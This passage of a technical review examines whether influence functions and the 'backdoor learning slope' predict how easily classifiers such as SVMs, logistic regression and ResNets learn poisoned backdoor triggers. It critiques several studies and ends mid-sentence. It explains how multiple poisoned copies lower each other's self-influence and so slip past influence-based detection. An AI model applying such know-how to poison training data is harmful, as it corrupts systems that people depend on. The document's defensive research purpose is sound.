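Koh and colleagues constructed two datasets in which the estimates do not rank groups in the order of their actual effects. One has copies of four distinct points, two on each of two perpendicular axes. They chose the points' distances from the origin so that kh was large for groups on one axis and small for groups on the other, which meant that a group with a small estimate could have a large effect. The other dataset has 120 points in 60 dimensions, with λ = 0.001. They searched for pairs of points for which influence and the Newton step moved the parameters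 in very different directions, then solved for a test point at which the two estimates of the effect differed. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs.

Both examples are artificial and show only that such failures are possible. But the first depends on a group that supplies most of the curvature in some direction, which describes a backdoor rather well. In the dark corner case, the poisoned points supply all of the data's curvature along the trigger. Stronger regularization makes kh smaller. Koh and colleagues prove that the correction factor for identical copies is at most 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature the data contribute in any direction. In their experiments, too, the correlation generally rose with λ.

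### Adding points instead of removing them

These experiments removed training points, while the backdoor learning slope starts from a clean model and adds them. Koh and colleagues point out that the error changes direction when points are added, so influence tends to overestimate their effect. They suggest this overestimation might make influence useful for evaluating how vulnerable a dataset and model are to poisoning.

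The same algebra explains the reversal. When k identical points are added, the factor becomes 1/(1 + kh), where h is now computed with the clean model's Hessian. A point already in the training set has a leverage of at most 1, because its own curvature is part of H. There is no such limit on the leverage of a hypothetical poisoned point, so the overestimate can be very large.

In the ridge example with λ = 1 and t = 1, both errors occur on the same pair of models. Adding the poisoned point lowers the triggered loss by 1.41, but the slope at the clean model predicts a fall of 3.98. The slope at the poisoned model predicts that removing the point would raise the loss by only 0.43.

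Part of the error comes from assuming the loss changes linearly, which overstates any decrease. This fits the exception that Koh and colleagues found for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. They suggest using influence to estimate the new parameters, then computing the loss directly from those parameters. In the ridge example, this gives a final loss of 0.02, which is at least possible, but the true value is 0.42, so the estimate still overstates the backdoor's success.

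### A second-order correction

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, included the next term in the expansion. The ordinary estimate is linear in the weight given to the group. The added term is quadratic in that weight and depends on how the group's average curvature differs from the dataset's. A large random group has nearly the same average curvature as the dataset, so the term is small. The term matters more for a group whose members resemble one another. Computing it takes little extra work, but the estimate for a group is then no longer the sum of the estimates for its members.

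They compared both versions with retraining on logistic regression, removing groups of between 1.6% and 60% of the training data. On a synthetic dataset with 10,000 points and only five features, the second-order estimates stayed fairly close to the true effects even with 60% of the data removed. On MNIST they report the improvement in Pearson correlation, which measures how close two sets of numbers are to a straight-line relationship:

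- With half of the data removed, the second-order correlation was more than 55% higher than the ordinary one.
- With more than 36% removed, the gain was almost always above 40%.
- For groups of images from the same class, the gain was at least 15% at every size.
- For small random groups, there was little gain.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a 55% improvement means that the ordinary estimate had a correlation below 0.65 when half of the data was removed. This looks much worse than the results of Koh and colleagues, but the groups were larger, and Basu and colleagues compared groups only with others of the same size, so the tendency of larger groups to have larger effects could not raise the correlation. Few attackers could poison half of a training set, so the result for similar images is more relevant to backdoors. It suggests that interactions within a group matter even when the group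 is small.

### Rescaling when parameters are many

The number of parameters relative to the amount of data affects how closely the estimate matches retraining, even when only one point is removed. In a binary logistic regression, the leverages of the training points add up to at most the number of parameters, so the average leverage is at most the number of parameters divided by the number of points. With 512 features, this limit is 0.013 for 40,000 movie reviews, and removing an average review changes the Hessian very little. For 1,600 sound recordings, the limit is 0.32.

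Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by taking a separate Newton step for each point. In logistic regression, this means dividing the point's influence by 1 − h, where h is its leverage. A leverage of 0.013 raises the estimate by about 1%, and a leverage of 0.32 raises it by 47%. The estimated effect of a group is still the sum over its members, and the method needs no additional matrix inversion.

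The tests covered five binary classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points. The removed groups included both random points and clusters of similar points. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining in nearly every case, while ordinary influence estimates were usually too small. On Dogfish, which has more features than training images, ordinary influence became accurate only when the regularization strength, λ, was high. The rescaled estimates were accurate across the range of λ. A developer who uses ordinary influence to study the effect of λ should therefore expect the error to vary with λ.

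Rubinstein and Hopkins also ran a small poisoning test, in which they trained a logistic regression on images of trucks and automobiles after adding one test image with the wrong label to the training set. They then estimated how removing that image would change the model's output on it. Ordinary influence underestimated the change, and the rescaled estimates were much closer. They argue that an attacker could exploit this gap to hide from a detector based on ordinary influence, but they do not expect the rescaled version to be a secure general defence either. The test used only one poisoned image at a time and no trigger, so it is evidence about mislabelled data and not about backdoors.

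Their method also suggests why ordinary influence so often ranks groups correctly, which Koh and colleagues had left unexplained. If most points have similar leverage, ordinary influence underestimates the effect of every group by about the same factor, so it still ranks them correctly. On a dataset of cat and dog images, however, the error depended on how the groups were chosen, and ordinary influence ranked them in the wrong order, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

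Rescaling each point separately may not be enough for a backdoor. The proof that the sum of the rescaled estimates stays close to a full Newton step assumes that different training points mostly affect the parameters in different directions. Poisoned points break this assumption because they share a trigger. If the ridge example with λ = 1 and t = 1 contains ten copies of the poisoned point, each copy has a leverage of only 0.09, because the other nine supply nearly all of the remaining curvature in that direction. Rescaling therefore raises the estimated effect of removing all ten by only 10%, but the parameters move about twelve times as far as ordinary influence predicts. Identical copies are an extreme case, and the good results on clusters of similar points suggest that the error is smaller on real data.

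### How the errors grow

Earlier proofs of these estimates' accuracy required the loss to have a minimum amount of curvature at every parameter setting. Logistic regression without a penalty doesn't meet this requirement, because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. With a penalty of strength λ, the guaranteed error bound is proportional to 1/λ³, which is too loose to be useful when λ is small. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, replaced this requirement with conditions that apply only near the Newton step.

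They then worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression on random Gaussian data, with n points, d features and k points removed. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the typical sizes are:

| | Random group | Worst possible group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step compared with retraining | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence compared with Newton step | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² |

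When the number of features, d, is much larger than the number of removed points, k, the error of the influence estimate is about √(d/k) times that of the Newton step. With 512 features and eight removed points, it is about eight times as large. For the worst possible group, the Newton step loses this advantage once k is larger than d, because the k² term then dominates both errors. Poisoned points are closer to a worst-case group than to a random sample, since an attacker chose them to work together.

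The proof covers only cases where k and d are both much smaller than √n. The MNIST experiments of Cinà and colleagues fall well outside this range, because they used 1,500 training images with 784 pixels each, and √1,500 is about 39. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the growth for random groups is much the same beyond this range.

The same paper corrects for large groups by multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k), a factor that also appears in Basu and colleagues' formula. The correction raises the estimate by 11% when the group is a tenth of the data, and in experiments on random groups it brought the accuracy close to that of the Newton step. It is the same for all groups of a given size, so it cannot change their order. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) also traces the inaccuracy of influence estimates to the assumption that observations far outnumber parameters,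 and proposes a different approximation that takes a similar amount of computation.

Researchers usually avoid the full Newton step because it requires a new matrix inversion for every group. This matters less for backdoors, where the developer has only one group of poisoned points for each trigger. Adding the poison's curvature to the clean Hessian and solving once more would take little compute for a small convex learner.

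In logistic regression, a Newton step from the clean model would improve the estimate less than the removal experiments suggest. A poisoned image adds little curvature while the model gives its original class a high probability, and much more once the predicted probabilities are close to even. The Newton step uses the small initial curvature throughout, so it misses most of the curvature that the poisoned images will add and still overestimates their effect.

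### Ordering models instead of groups

The rank correlations in these studies compare groups of training points within one model. They are relevant evidence for a developer who wants to know which of several triggers a given model would learn fastest, although the experiments removed points and used no triggers. Choosing λ requires comparing different models, and a high correlation within each model does not guarantee the right order across models.

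Weak regularization gives the poisoned points higher leverage, so influence overestimates their effect most in the most vulnerable models. This exaggerates the gap between weakly and strongly regularized models but does not necessarily reverse their order. In the ridge example, the order is always right if the trigger and the number of copies stay fixed, because the slope and the real fall in loss both shrink as λ rises. The comparison in that example was misleading because the trigger strength changed along with λ.

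There is no such proof for a logistic regression or an SVM trained on real images, where the poisoned points differ from one another. The order is also less certain when the models differ in more than λ, because changing the features or the RBF kernel width changes which directions have low curvature. The leverage of the poisoned points could then rise in one model and fall in another, much as it differed between groups of cat and dog images.

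Even when the order is right, a tenfold difference between steep slopes is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. With t = 1, the ridge example has a raw slope of −40 at λ = 0.1 and −400 at λ = 0.01. After retraining with the poisoned point, the two models give that point scores of 0.82 and 0.98, so the backdoor works in both. For a convex learner, the developer can check the estimates by training on the poisoned data at a few values of λ, including some where the slopes are close and the order is most in doubt.

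## Experiments on convex learners with corrupted training data

### Finding flipped labels in a spam dataset

In their spam experiment, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on the words in 4,147 emails. About 415 had flipped labels, and none contained a trigger. Koh and Liang ordered the emails for inspection by self-influence, which estimates how much the model's loss on an email would increase if that email were removed from the training set.

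The advantage of this ranking held across 40 repeats with different flipped labels, and test accuracy also recovered sooner. The formula for logistic regression suggests why this ranking beats ranking by training loss. The magnitude of an email's self-influence is σ(−y w·x)² · xᵀH⁻¹x. Training loss reflects only the first factor, which measures how badly the model fits the label. The second factor is large for an email with unusual words, because few other emails constrain the model's weights on those words. The model can therefore partly fit a wrong label on such an email, which lowers its loss and makes the error harder to spot by loss.

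The success of the spam test does not carry over to backdoors, because random flips mostly act independently while poisoned points reinforce one another. In the ridge example with λ = 1 and t = 1, a single poisoned point has a self-influence of 0.43 and each clean point has 0.003, so an inspector checking points from highest self-influence down would find the poison first. With ten copies of the poisoned point, each copy's self-influence drops to 0.0024, because the other nine would keep the backdoor in place if one were removed. Each clean point now has 0.0047, so the inspector would check all ten clean points before reaching any poison. Ranking by training loss would give the same order.

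### The design of the main study

Cinà and colleagues studied poisoned samples that have not yet been added to the training set. They built nine two-class tasks, three each from MNIST, CIFAR10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels) and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Each task had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The main results cover the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST, airplane and frog from CIFAR10, and tench (a fish) and truck from Imagenette. Cinà and colleagues report similar results for the other six pairs.

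The four convex learners received raw pixels for MNIST and AlexNet features for the photographs. The attacks used these triggers:

| Dataset | Weaker trigger | Stronger trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 patch, 1% of the image | 6 × 6 patch, 5% |
| CIFAR10 | 8 × 8 patch, 6% of the image | 16 × 16 patch, 25% |
| Imagenette | Pattern over the whole image, maximum intensity 10 | The same kind of pattern, maximum intensity 75 |

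The patches had random pixel values and sat in the lower right corner of the image. Cinà and colleagues call the weaker Imagenette pattern almost imperceptible, but the larger CIFAR10 patch covers a quarter of the image, and anyone who looked at the poisoned images would notice it.

The attack aimed to make the model classify a triggered 7 as a 1 and a triggered 1 as a 7. A linear model cannot learn this with a single trigger, because a patch in an otherwise dark corner adds the same amount to every image's score. If that amount pushes 7s towards the 1s, it also pushes 1s further into their own class. Cinà and colleagues therefore gave each class its own trigger, so that the model could learn a positive shift for one patch and a negative shift for the other.

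Cinà and colleagues drew learning curves with poison fractions of 1%, 10% and 20%, and used 10% for the backdoor learning slope, θ. For 1,500 images, that is 15, 150 and 300 poisoned points. In the 2022 preprint, they describe the attack as altering 10% of the training data, but their formula adds poisoned points to a clean set. If they altered images in place, the clean model at β = 0 was trained on only 1,350 images, a small difference for tasks this easy.

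For the linear learners, the stated grid has ten values of λ between 0.0001 and 100, extended down to 0.00001 for Imagenette. For the RBF SVM, the grid combines ten values of λ between 0.1 and 100 with five values of the kernel width parameter γ, giving 50 settings. The values of γ run from 0.0005 to 0.05 on MNIST, and the ranges are lower for the photographs.

Some of these choices make it easier to find a model that is both accurate and resistant. Cinà and colleagues picked the MNIST pairs on which their models had the highest clean accuracy. AlexNet was designed to classify ImageNet, the source of the Imagenette images, so its features probably already separate a tench from a truck very well. A strongly regularized model can still do an easy task but would lose more accuracy on a hard one.

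### What makes the backdoor learning curve steeper

Cinà and colleagues introduce the curves with an RBF SVM on artificial two-dimensional data. Their workshop version compares λ = 10 with λ = 1. The model with λ = 10, which is more strongly regularized, fits the poisoned points only when β is high. With λ = 1, the boundary bends around these points at a low β, when they still have much less weight than the clean points.

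The curves on real images follow the same pattern. The loss on triggered test images falls faster when λ is smaller, when the poison fraction is larger, and when the trigger is larger or more visible. Weakly regularized models learn the backdoor quickly even at a low poison fraction, and a larger trigger speeds up learning most in these models. The loss on clean test images stays almost constant if the model is flexible enough, even when 20% of the training data is poisoned.

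The curves also start at different losses. In the workshop version's plots for logistic regression on MNIST, the loss axis extends to about 5 with λ = 10 and to about 15 with λ = 0.01. The weakly regularized model is more confident that a triggered 7 is still a 7, so its loss against the attacker's label starts higher. As the ridge example showed, a loss that starts higher and falls more steeply does not always mean that the label changes at a lower β.

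For the RBF SVM, Cinà and colleagues found that lowering γ flattens the curves and raises the test loss, partly because a lower γ acts as stronger regularization. The kernel's similarity between two images x and x′ is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). When γ is very small, this is close to 1 − γ‖x − x′‖², and the only part that affects the classifier, apart from a constant offset, is 2γ x·x′. The model then behaves like a linear SVM with its similarities multiplied by 2γ, which is equivalent to a linear SVM with regularization strength λ/(2γ). With γ = 0.0005, an RBF SVM with λ = 1 is roughly a linear SVM with λ = 1,000. Lowering γ therefore straightens the boundary and strengthens the penalty at the same time, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

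### Accurate models that resist the backdoor

The most useful finding for a developer is that some settings keep clean accuracy high while the backdoor mostly fails. The workshop version gives backdoor success rates for the linear learners after training with 10% poison. Cinà and colleagues report these for the main MNIST and CIFAR10 pairs:

| Task and learner | Strong regularization | Success rate | Weak regularization | Success rate |
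|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 against 1, logistic regression | λ = 10 | 28% | λ = 0.01 | 96% |
| 7 against 1, linear SVM | λ = 100 | 19% | λ = 0.1 | 96% |
| 7 against 1, ridge | λ = 1,000 | 3% | λ = 1 | 100% |
| Airplane against frog, logistic regression | λ = 1,000 | 42% | λ = 0.1 | 93% |
| Airplane against frog, linear SVM | λ = 10,000 | 32% | λ = 0.1 | 92% |
| Airplane against frog, ridge | λ = 10,000 | 27% | λ = 100 | 95% |

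The other four MNIST and CIFAR10 pairs show gaps of similar size. Cinà and colleagues report that clean accuracy was above 90% for every setting on these datasets except one RBF SVM, which reached 75%. Strong regularization therefore left the linear classifiers accurate on clean data.

The protection this provides varies a lot. The ridge classifier on MNIST hardly learned the backdoor, since a success rate of 3% could come from ordinary errors. The 42% success rate on airplanes and frogs is far below 93%, but a backdoor that causes errors on two out of five triggered images would still be useful to an attacker. The 90% threshold also allows a large loss of accuracy, since a model that fell from 99% to 91% clean accuracy would pass it while making nine times as many errors. In the 2024 article, Cinà and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as negligible for well-regularized models, but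 they show it in plots and do not state the loss for each setting.

The table also shows that no single λ is safe for every model. A linear SVM with λ = 100 mostly resists the backdoor on MNIST, but a ridge classifier with the same λ on CIFAR10 gives the attacker's label to 95% of triggered images. The right value depends on the loss, the number of training points and the scale of the features, so a developer has to find it again for each model.

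With the stronger triggers, fewer settings combine high accuracy with resistance, and for some learners there seem to be none. The accuracy axis begins at about 0.5 in the plot for the linear SVM on CIFAR10 with the 16 × 16 patch, and at about 0.6 in the plot for the ridge classifier on Imagenette with the more visible pattern. These plots include backdoor success at every setting shown, so even the most resistant of these models assigned the attacker's label to roughly half of the triggered images or more.

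The t²/λ term in the ridge example predicts this. Doubling the side of a random patch quadruples its pixel count and raises t² about fourfold on average. In a linear model on raw pixels, the developer would have to raise λ about fourfold to cancel this, and every increase in λ also worsens the fit to the clean data somewhat. The larger patch is easier to see, however, so regularization is most useful when inspection of the training images, or something else, limits how visible a trigger can be.

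### How the weights grow and turn

Cinà and colleagues explain these results in terms of complexity. In their account, a model has to become much more complex to learn a backdoor, and strong regularization prevents this. They tested the idea with two measures of how the weights change as β rises. Here w₀ is the weight vector of the clean model and w_β is the weight vector at poison weight β:

ρ = ‖w_β‖

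ν = ½(1 − w₀·w_β / (‖w₀‖‖w_β‖))

The length of the weight vector, ρ, is used as the measure of complexity because the penalty acts on this length. The change in the vector's direction, ν, is 0 if the direction stays the same, 0.5 if the new weights are at right angles to the old ones, and 1 if they point the opposite way. Cinà and colleagues call ν a rescaled angle, but it depends on the cosine of the angle, so a turn of 60 degrees gives 0.25 instead of a third.

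As the linear classifiers learned the backdoor, ρ grew and the direction of their weights changed considerably. In the workshop version's plots for 7 against 1, ν reaches about 0.3 for logistic regression, a turn of roughly 66 degrees. Images of the weights show that a linear SVM poisoned on MNIST has large weights in the lower right corner, where the trigger is. For the CIFAR10 model, the gradient of the score with respect to the image is also larger there after poisoning.

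Unlike a linear model, the RBF SVM could learn the backdoor with little growth in ρ when γ was large and λ was small, because it was already flexible enough to bend its boundary around the poisoned points. With a small γ, it behaved like a linear model and its weights had to grow. Among the MNIST tasks, the exception was 5 against 2, where the weights did not grow. Cinà and colleagues suggest that the clean classifier for this pair was already quite complex.

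ρ grew in these models, but learning a backdoor does not require it to grow. In the ridge example with λ = 1 and t = 1, the length of the weight vector grows from 0.91 to 1.23 and the backdoor works. With λ = 10 and t = 3, the backdoor also works, but the length grows only from 0.50 to 0.52, and ν is 0.05. With λ = 10 and t = 1, the length falls from 0.50 to 0.45, although the model has begun to put weight on the trigger. The poisoned point contradicts the clean data on the class feature, so the weight on that feature shrinks, which reduces the length by more than the new trigger weight increases it.

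A strong trigger needs only a small weight to change the label, so a penalty on large weights does little to prevent the change. This account of why regularization fails against larger triggers is simpler than one in which the model must first become complex. It also means that a developer cannot treat a stable ρ as a sign that a model has no backdoor.

### Which training points matter to simple and complex models

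Cinà and colleagues also used influence retrospectively, as is usual, on SVMs already trained with 10% poisoned data. For one test image from each dataset, they displayed the seven training images that most influenced the prediction. Many of the seven carried the trigger when the model was complex, but not when it was simple.

This fits the finding that simple models resist the backdoor, but it rests on one test image per dataset and model. It also does not provide a way to find poisoned training points, because the test image was itself poisoned, as Cinà and colleagues state in the workshop version. A defender who does not know the trigger has no such image and has to rank training points by something like self-influence, which can miss poisoned points that resemble one another.

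### Contradictions about the direction of λ

Several passages in these papers contradict the main conclusion about regularization. In both the 2024 article and the 2022 preprint, Cinà and colleagues place the accurate and resistant region for linear models among "low-regularized classifiers". The success rates above show the opposite, and they themselves advise regularizing as much as clean accuracy allows. In the workshop version, they associate small values of λ with strong regularization, although their formula multiplies the penalty by λ.

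The settings for the influential images have the same problem. The SVMs described as complex use λ = 0.01 on MNIST and 0.1 on the photographs, while those described as simple use 0.001 and 0.00001, which would make them more complex. The stated grid for linear learners stops at λ = 100, but the learning curves include values up to 100,000.

A mix-up between λ and C, where λ = 1/C, would explain most of this. If the grid from 0.0001 to 100 lists values of C, then λ runs from 0.01 to 10,000. Extending the grid to 0.00001 for Imagenette would raise the maximum λ to 100,000, which matches the largest value in the Imagenette curves. The SVMs described as simple would then have λ = 1,000 and λ = 100,000, which would in fact make them simple. The values for the complex SVMs fit better as λ, as stated, because C = 0.01 on MNIST would mean λ = 100, and the linear SVM mostly resisted the backdoor at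 that setting.

This reading still leaves some λ values unexplained. One CIFAR10 ridge curve uses λ = 100,000, which is outside the grid, whether stated or inverted. For the RBF SVM, the stated range of 0.1 to 100 excludes the MNIST curve at λ = 0.01, while the inverted range of 0.01 to 10 excludes the CIFAR10 curve at λ = 100.

The learning curves, the success rates and the derivation all support the conclusion that a larger λ makes these models more resistant, so it does not depend on the disputed passages. The mistake matters more to developers repeating the search. If they used the grid as stated for a ridge classifier on CIFAR10, they would probably find no resistant setting, because the attack still succeeds 95% of the time at λ = 100, the grid's largest value.

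### Whether θ predicts vulnerability

As evidence for θ, Cinà and colleagues give scatter plots of clean accuracy and backdoor success against θ. Each setting contributes one value of θ and the success rate of a model trained on the poisoned data. Backdoor success generally rises with θ, while clean accuracy stays high over much of the range.

In the workshop version, Cinà and colleagues describe the points for the RBF SVM on CIFAR10 as lying "roughly on the bisect line". They do not report a correlation for any plot, a value of θ above which the backdoor tends to work, or how much the results vary between random patches. In the article, θ is on a logarithmic scale, so points along a diagonal would mean that the success rate rises by a similar amount each time θ increases tenfold, not that the two are equal.

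For the linear learners, even a perfect rank correlation would be weak evidence, because each plot has about ten settings that differ only in λ. A larger λ tends to lower both θ and the success rate, so the two would be correlated even if θ contained no information beyond λ. A better test would be whether θ predicts the success rate more accurately than λ does.

The RBF SVM could provide such a test, because its 50 settings vary in both λ and γ, and λ alone does not determine their order. The scatter plots show only two of the five values of γ, but Cinà and colleagues also present heat maps across combinations of λ and γ, on CIFAR10 with the 8 × 8 patch and on Imagenette with the more visible pattern. They trained a model on poisoned data for each combination and measured its clean accuracy and backdoor success.

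The heat maps confirm that some settings are both accurate and resistant, at high λ and low γ. Cinà and colleagues conclude that both controls help but that λ matters more. They present the maps as a check on the reliability of θ, but the maps contain no values of θ. The two analyses agree in that both identify the same part of the grid. Testing the measure would require computing θ for all 50 combinations and comparing their ranking by θ with their ranking by success rate.

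#### Different scales for different learners

The values of θ cover very different ranges. On MNIST, the axis extends down to about 10⁻⁷ for the ridge classifier, 10⁻⁶ for the linear SVM and 10⁻⁴ for logistic regression. On Imagenette, the ridge axis reaches 10⁻⁹. The arctangent does not bring the learners onto a common scale, because it multiplies all small slopes by roughly 2/π (about 0.64) and so leaves their ratios almost unchanged.

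The ridge results on Imagenette also cast doubt on Cinà and colleagues' interpretation of a θ near zero as a sign that the classifier does not learn the trigger and is very robust. In the plot for the more visible pattern, θ falls as low as about 10⁻⁹, yet backdoor success never drops much below 60%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile for a ridge classifier. Its learning curve is convex on the poisoned points, so a θ of 10⁻⁹ would allow the loss on them to fall by less than two billionths. Triggered test images should behave much like the poisoned ones, and such a small fall could change a predicted label only if the clean model's score was already within about two billionths of zero.

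One possible explanation is that Cinà and colleagues normalized the losses differently when they computed the slope than when they trained the models. The workshop version shows signs of a similar inconsistency. Its formula sums the loss over test images, which would give SVM losses in the hundreds, but the plotted losses stay around 4 or below, so they must be averages. Alternatively, the visible pattern may have misled the clean model before any training on poisoned data. The slope could then be tiny even though most triggered images received the attacker's label. A developer can check for this by measuring the clean model's accuracy on triggered images.

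#### What the measure saves

In the 2022 preprint, Cinà and colleagues point out that computing θ does not require training on poisoned data for each setting, and they suggest using it to choose settings faster. The sentence saying this does not appear in the later article. On a poster for the workshop version, they claim that the measure can identify the region where models are both accurate and resistant.

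For one trigger, the slope saves only a little computation, because it replaces a single training run per setting on about 1,650 images, which a convex learner usually finishes quickly. The saving grows with the number of triggers. Testing 20 triggers on 50 settings directly takes 1,000 poisoned training runs, while computing the slope takes 50 clean runs and 1,000 much smaller calculations.

Without a threshold, a developer also cannot use θ to judge when a model is safe enough. Based on their results, Cinà and colleagues advise raising regularization until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable. A developer can do this by measuring only clean accuracy, without assuming a trigger or computing θ. The measure could help when a developer has to balance several controls, such as λ and γ, or wants to rank possible triggers for one model, but the published plots do not test it closely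 for either use.

### How the slope of a support vector machine was computed

Half of the learners in the study are SVMs, for which Koh and Liang had to smooth the hinge loss to get accurate estimates. Cinà and colleagues use an ordinary Hessian in the slope formula for all learners and do not explain how they obtained one for the SVMs.

The software used by Cinà and colleagues may indicate how they computed the SVM's Hessian. In the workshop version, they list SecML, a Python library for machine learning security, among their tools for mathematical calculations such as gradients. Two of the study's co-authors, Battista Biggio and Ambra Demontis, wrote the relevant part of the library with Melis. That code, *Source code for secml.ml.classifiers.gradients.mixin_classifier_gradient_svm*, includes a function that computes the Hessian of an SVM without smoothing the hinge loss. The function builds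 a matrix of kernel similarities between the training points that lie exactly on the margin, then adds a row and a column of ones, with a zero where they meet.

This is essentially the matrix that Cauwenberghs and Poggio use to calculate how the coefficients of the margin points change when they add a point gradually. The border of ones accounts for the classifier's constant offset and keeps the coefficients of the two classes in balance. If Cinà and colleagues used this function, their slope would be exact at β = 0 and would avoid the error that Koh and Liang found with the unsmoothed hinge. They also cite Cauwenberghs and Poggio for their derivation's assumption that the solution stays optimal as β rises. But none of this shows that they called the function.

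The difference would affect θ most for small triggers, which the unsmoothed-hinge calculation undervalues. The margin points correct this by limiting changes along directions found in clean images. The range of θ in the plots does not show which method Cinà and colleagues used, because both methods make the slope roughly proportional to 1/λ as long as the same points stay on the margin.

Even the exact slope holds only until some point joins or leaves the margin, which may happen at a very small β because 150 poisoned points gain weight together. Very strong regularization can also make every clean training point violate the margin. No points then remain on it, and the matrix is a single zero, which has no inverse. A developer would then have to estimate the slope by retraining at a small β.

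## Experiments on neural networks

The formula for the backdoor learning slope relies on three properties of a convex learner: the training objective has one minimum, training reaches it, and the Hessian there is invertible. Neural networks usually have none of these properties, which makes the formula less reliable and retraining harder to use as a check.

### What goes wrong without convexity

A network's training loss can have many minima, so retraining after removing an example may end at different parameters depending on whether it restarts from the random starting point or continues from the current parameters. Influence describes small movements around the current parameters, so it corresponds more closely to continued training.

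Developers also tend to stop training a network early, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The gradients then do not sum to zero, although the derivation assumes they do. If the developer removes an example and resumes training, much of the change in the network may come from the extra training rather than the removal.

Away from a minimum, the objective may curve downwards in some directions and be flat in others. The Hessian has no inverse if the objective is flat in any direction, and downward curvature reverses the sign of the estimated influence along that direction. To correct for this, Koh and Liang added a small constant, the damping term, to the curvature in every direction. Other researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as a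 function of the parameters. For common losses, this matrix has no negative curvature.

Damping is a particular problem for backdoors. With damping of 0.001, a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes almost exactly what it would without damping, but a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 contributes 909 times the product of the two gradients' components instead of 10,000 times. If the trigger lies in flat directions, as it does for many convex learners, damping reduces its estimated influence about elevenfold.

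### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the damped estimate on a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) trained on MNIST. They removed influential training images one at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss. The correlation was 0.86, which suggested that the method might still work without convexity.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They found that the accuracy of influence estimates, measured against retraining, depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of its regularization, the method used to approximate the inverse Hessian, and even the choice of test input. Stronger regularization improved accuracy, but they concluded that the estimates were often wrong.

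Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed that the estimates match retraining poorly but disagreed about what this means. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three alternatives. These were retraining from the original starting point, continued training from the finished network, and a quantity that they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The rank correlations for five networks trained on MNIST were:

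| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates had almost no correlation with the effects of retraining from scratch. Some of this may be noise, because removing one random image from about 6,000 has a tiny effect that small differences between training runs can easily hide. Noise was less of a problem in Koh and Liang's test because they chose influential images. They also continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. Their correlation of 0.86 is therefore consistent with the correlations near zero, but only the latter describe what happens when a developer retrains from scratch without a typical training example.

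### What the estimates track instead

Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence and retraining into five parts:

- The finished network and the random starting point can lead to different minima.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- Retraining includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
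- The software only approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient.

In a logistic regression with a penalty, all five sources of mismatch between the influence estimates and retraining were small. In the networks, the first three on the list accounted for most of the mismatch. These three arise because retraining and the influence formula measure different quantities, not because of numerical error.

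The PBRF is meant to be the question that the formula does answer. If f(w, x) is the network's output and ŵ are its current parameters, the PBRF for removing a training point z is the w that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(f(w, xᵢ), f(ŵ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, w) + (δ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²

The Bregman divergence D measures how far the network's outputs on the training data have moved from their current values. For squared error or cross-entropy, minimizing this term is equivalent to training on the same inputs with the network's own predictions as the labels. The current parameters are therefore optimal when ε = 0, even if training stopped early. The middle term raises the loss on z, and the last term is damping with strength δ.

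For a poisoned point that the developer is considering adding, the middle term changes sign. The PBRF then describes how the network would respond to a small amount of poison if it had to keep its predictions on the clean data and stay close to its current parameters. This resembles a short period of further training on slightly poisoned data, so the PBRF could be a reasonable model of an attack on a network that is about to be fine-tuned (trained further on a new dataset). It is much less informative about a network trained from scratch on poisoned data, because that network is exposed to the poison before its predictions have stabilized.

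The close match with the PBRF was found for single examples. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply, and continued training diverged further from retraining from scratch. Stronger regularization reduced all five parts of the mismatch. As with convex learners, comparing weakly and strongly regularized models therefore means comparing estimates of different accuracy.

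### A slope estimated by training on the poison

In their 2024 article, Cinà and colleagues avoided the Hessian when they extended the backdoor learning slope to networks. They replaced the derivative with a finite difference:

raw slope ≈ (L(h) − L(0)) / h

Here L(β) is the backdoor learning curve. The article gives results for h = 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, converted to θ with the same arctangent as before.

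This method loses the main advantage of the influence formula, because the developer has to train on the poison. Each new trigger requires another training run at weight h. With the same amount of computation, the developer could train at β = 1 and measure the backdoor success rate directly.

A small h also magnifies noise. Suppose two training runs on identical data differ by 0.1 in their loss on triggered inputs. Dividing by h = 0.01 turns this difference into a raw slope of 10 or −10, which gives θ = 0.94 or −0.94. Chance alone could then produce a value that looks like extreme vulnerability, unless the developer controls the randomness or averages over many runs.

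Cinà and colleagues applied the method to ResNet18 and ResNet50, two standard image networks of different sizes. They started from pre-trained versions and fine-tuned them on all ten classes of Imagenette, using a trigger pattern that covered the whole image. The attack aimed to move each class to the next. To vary complexity, they changed the size of the network and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of λ. Their results were:

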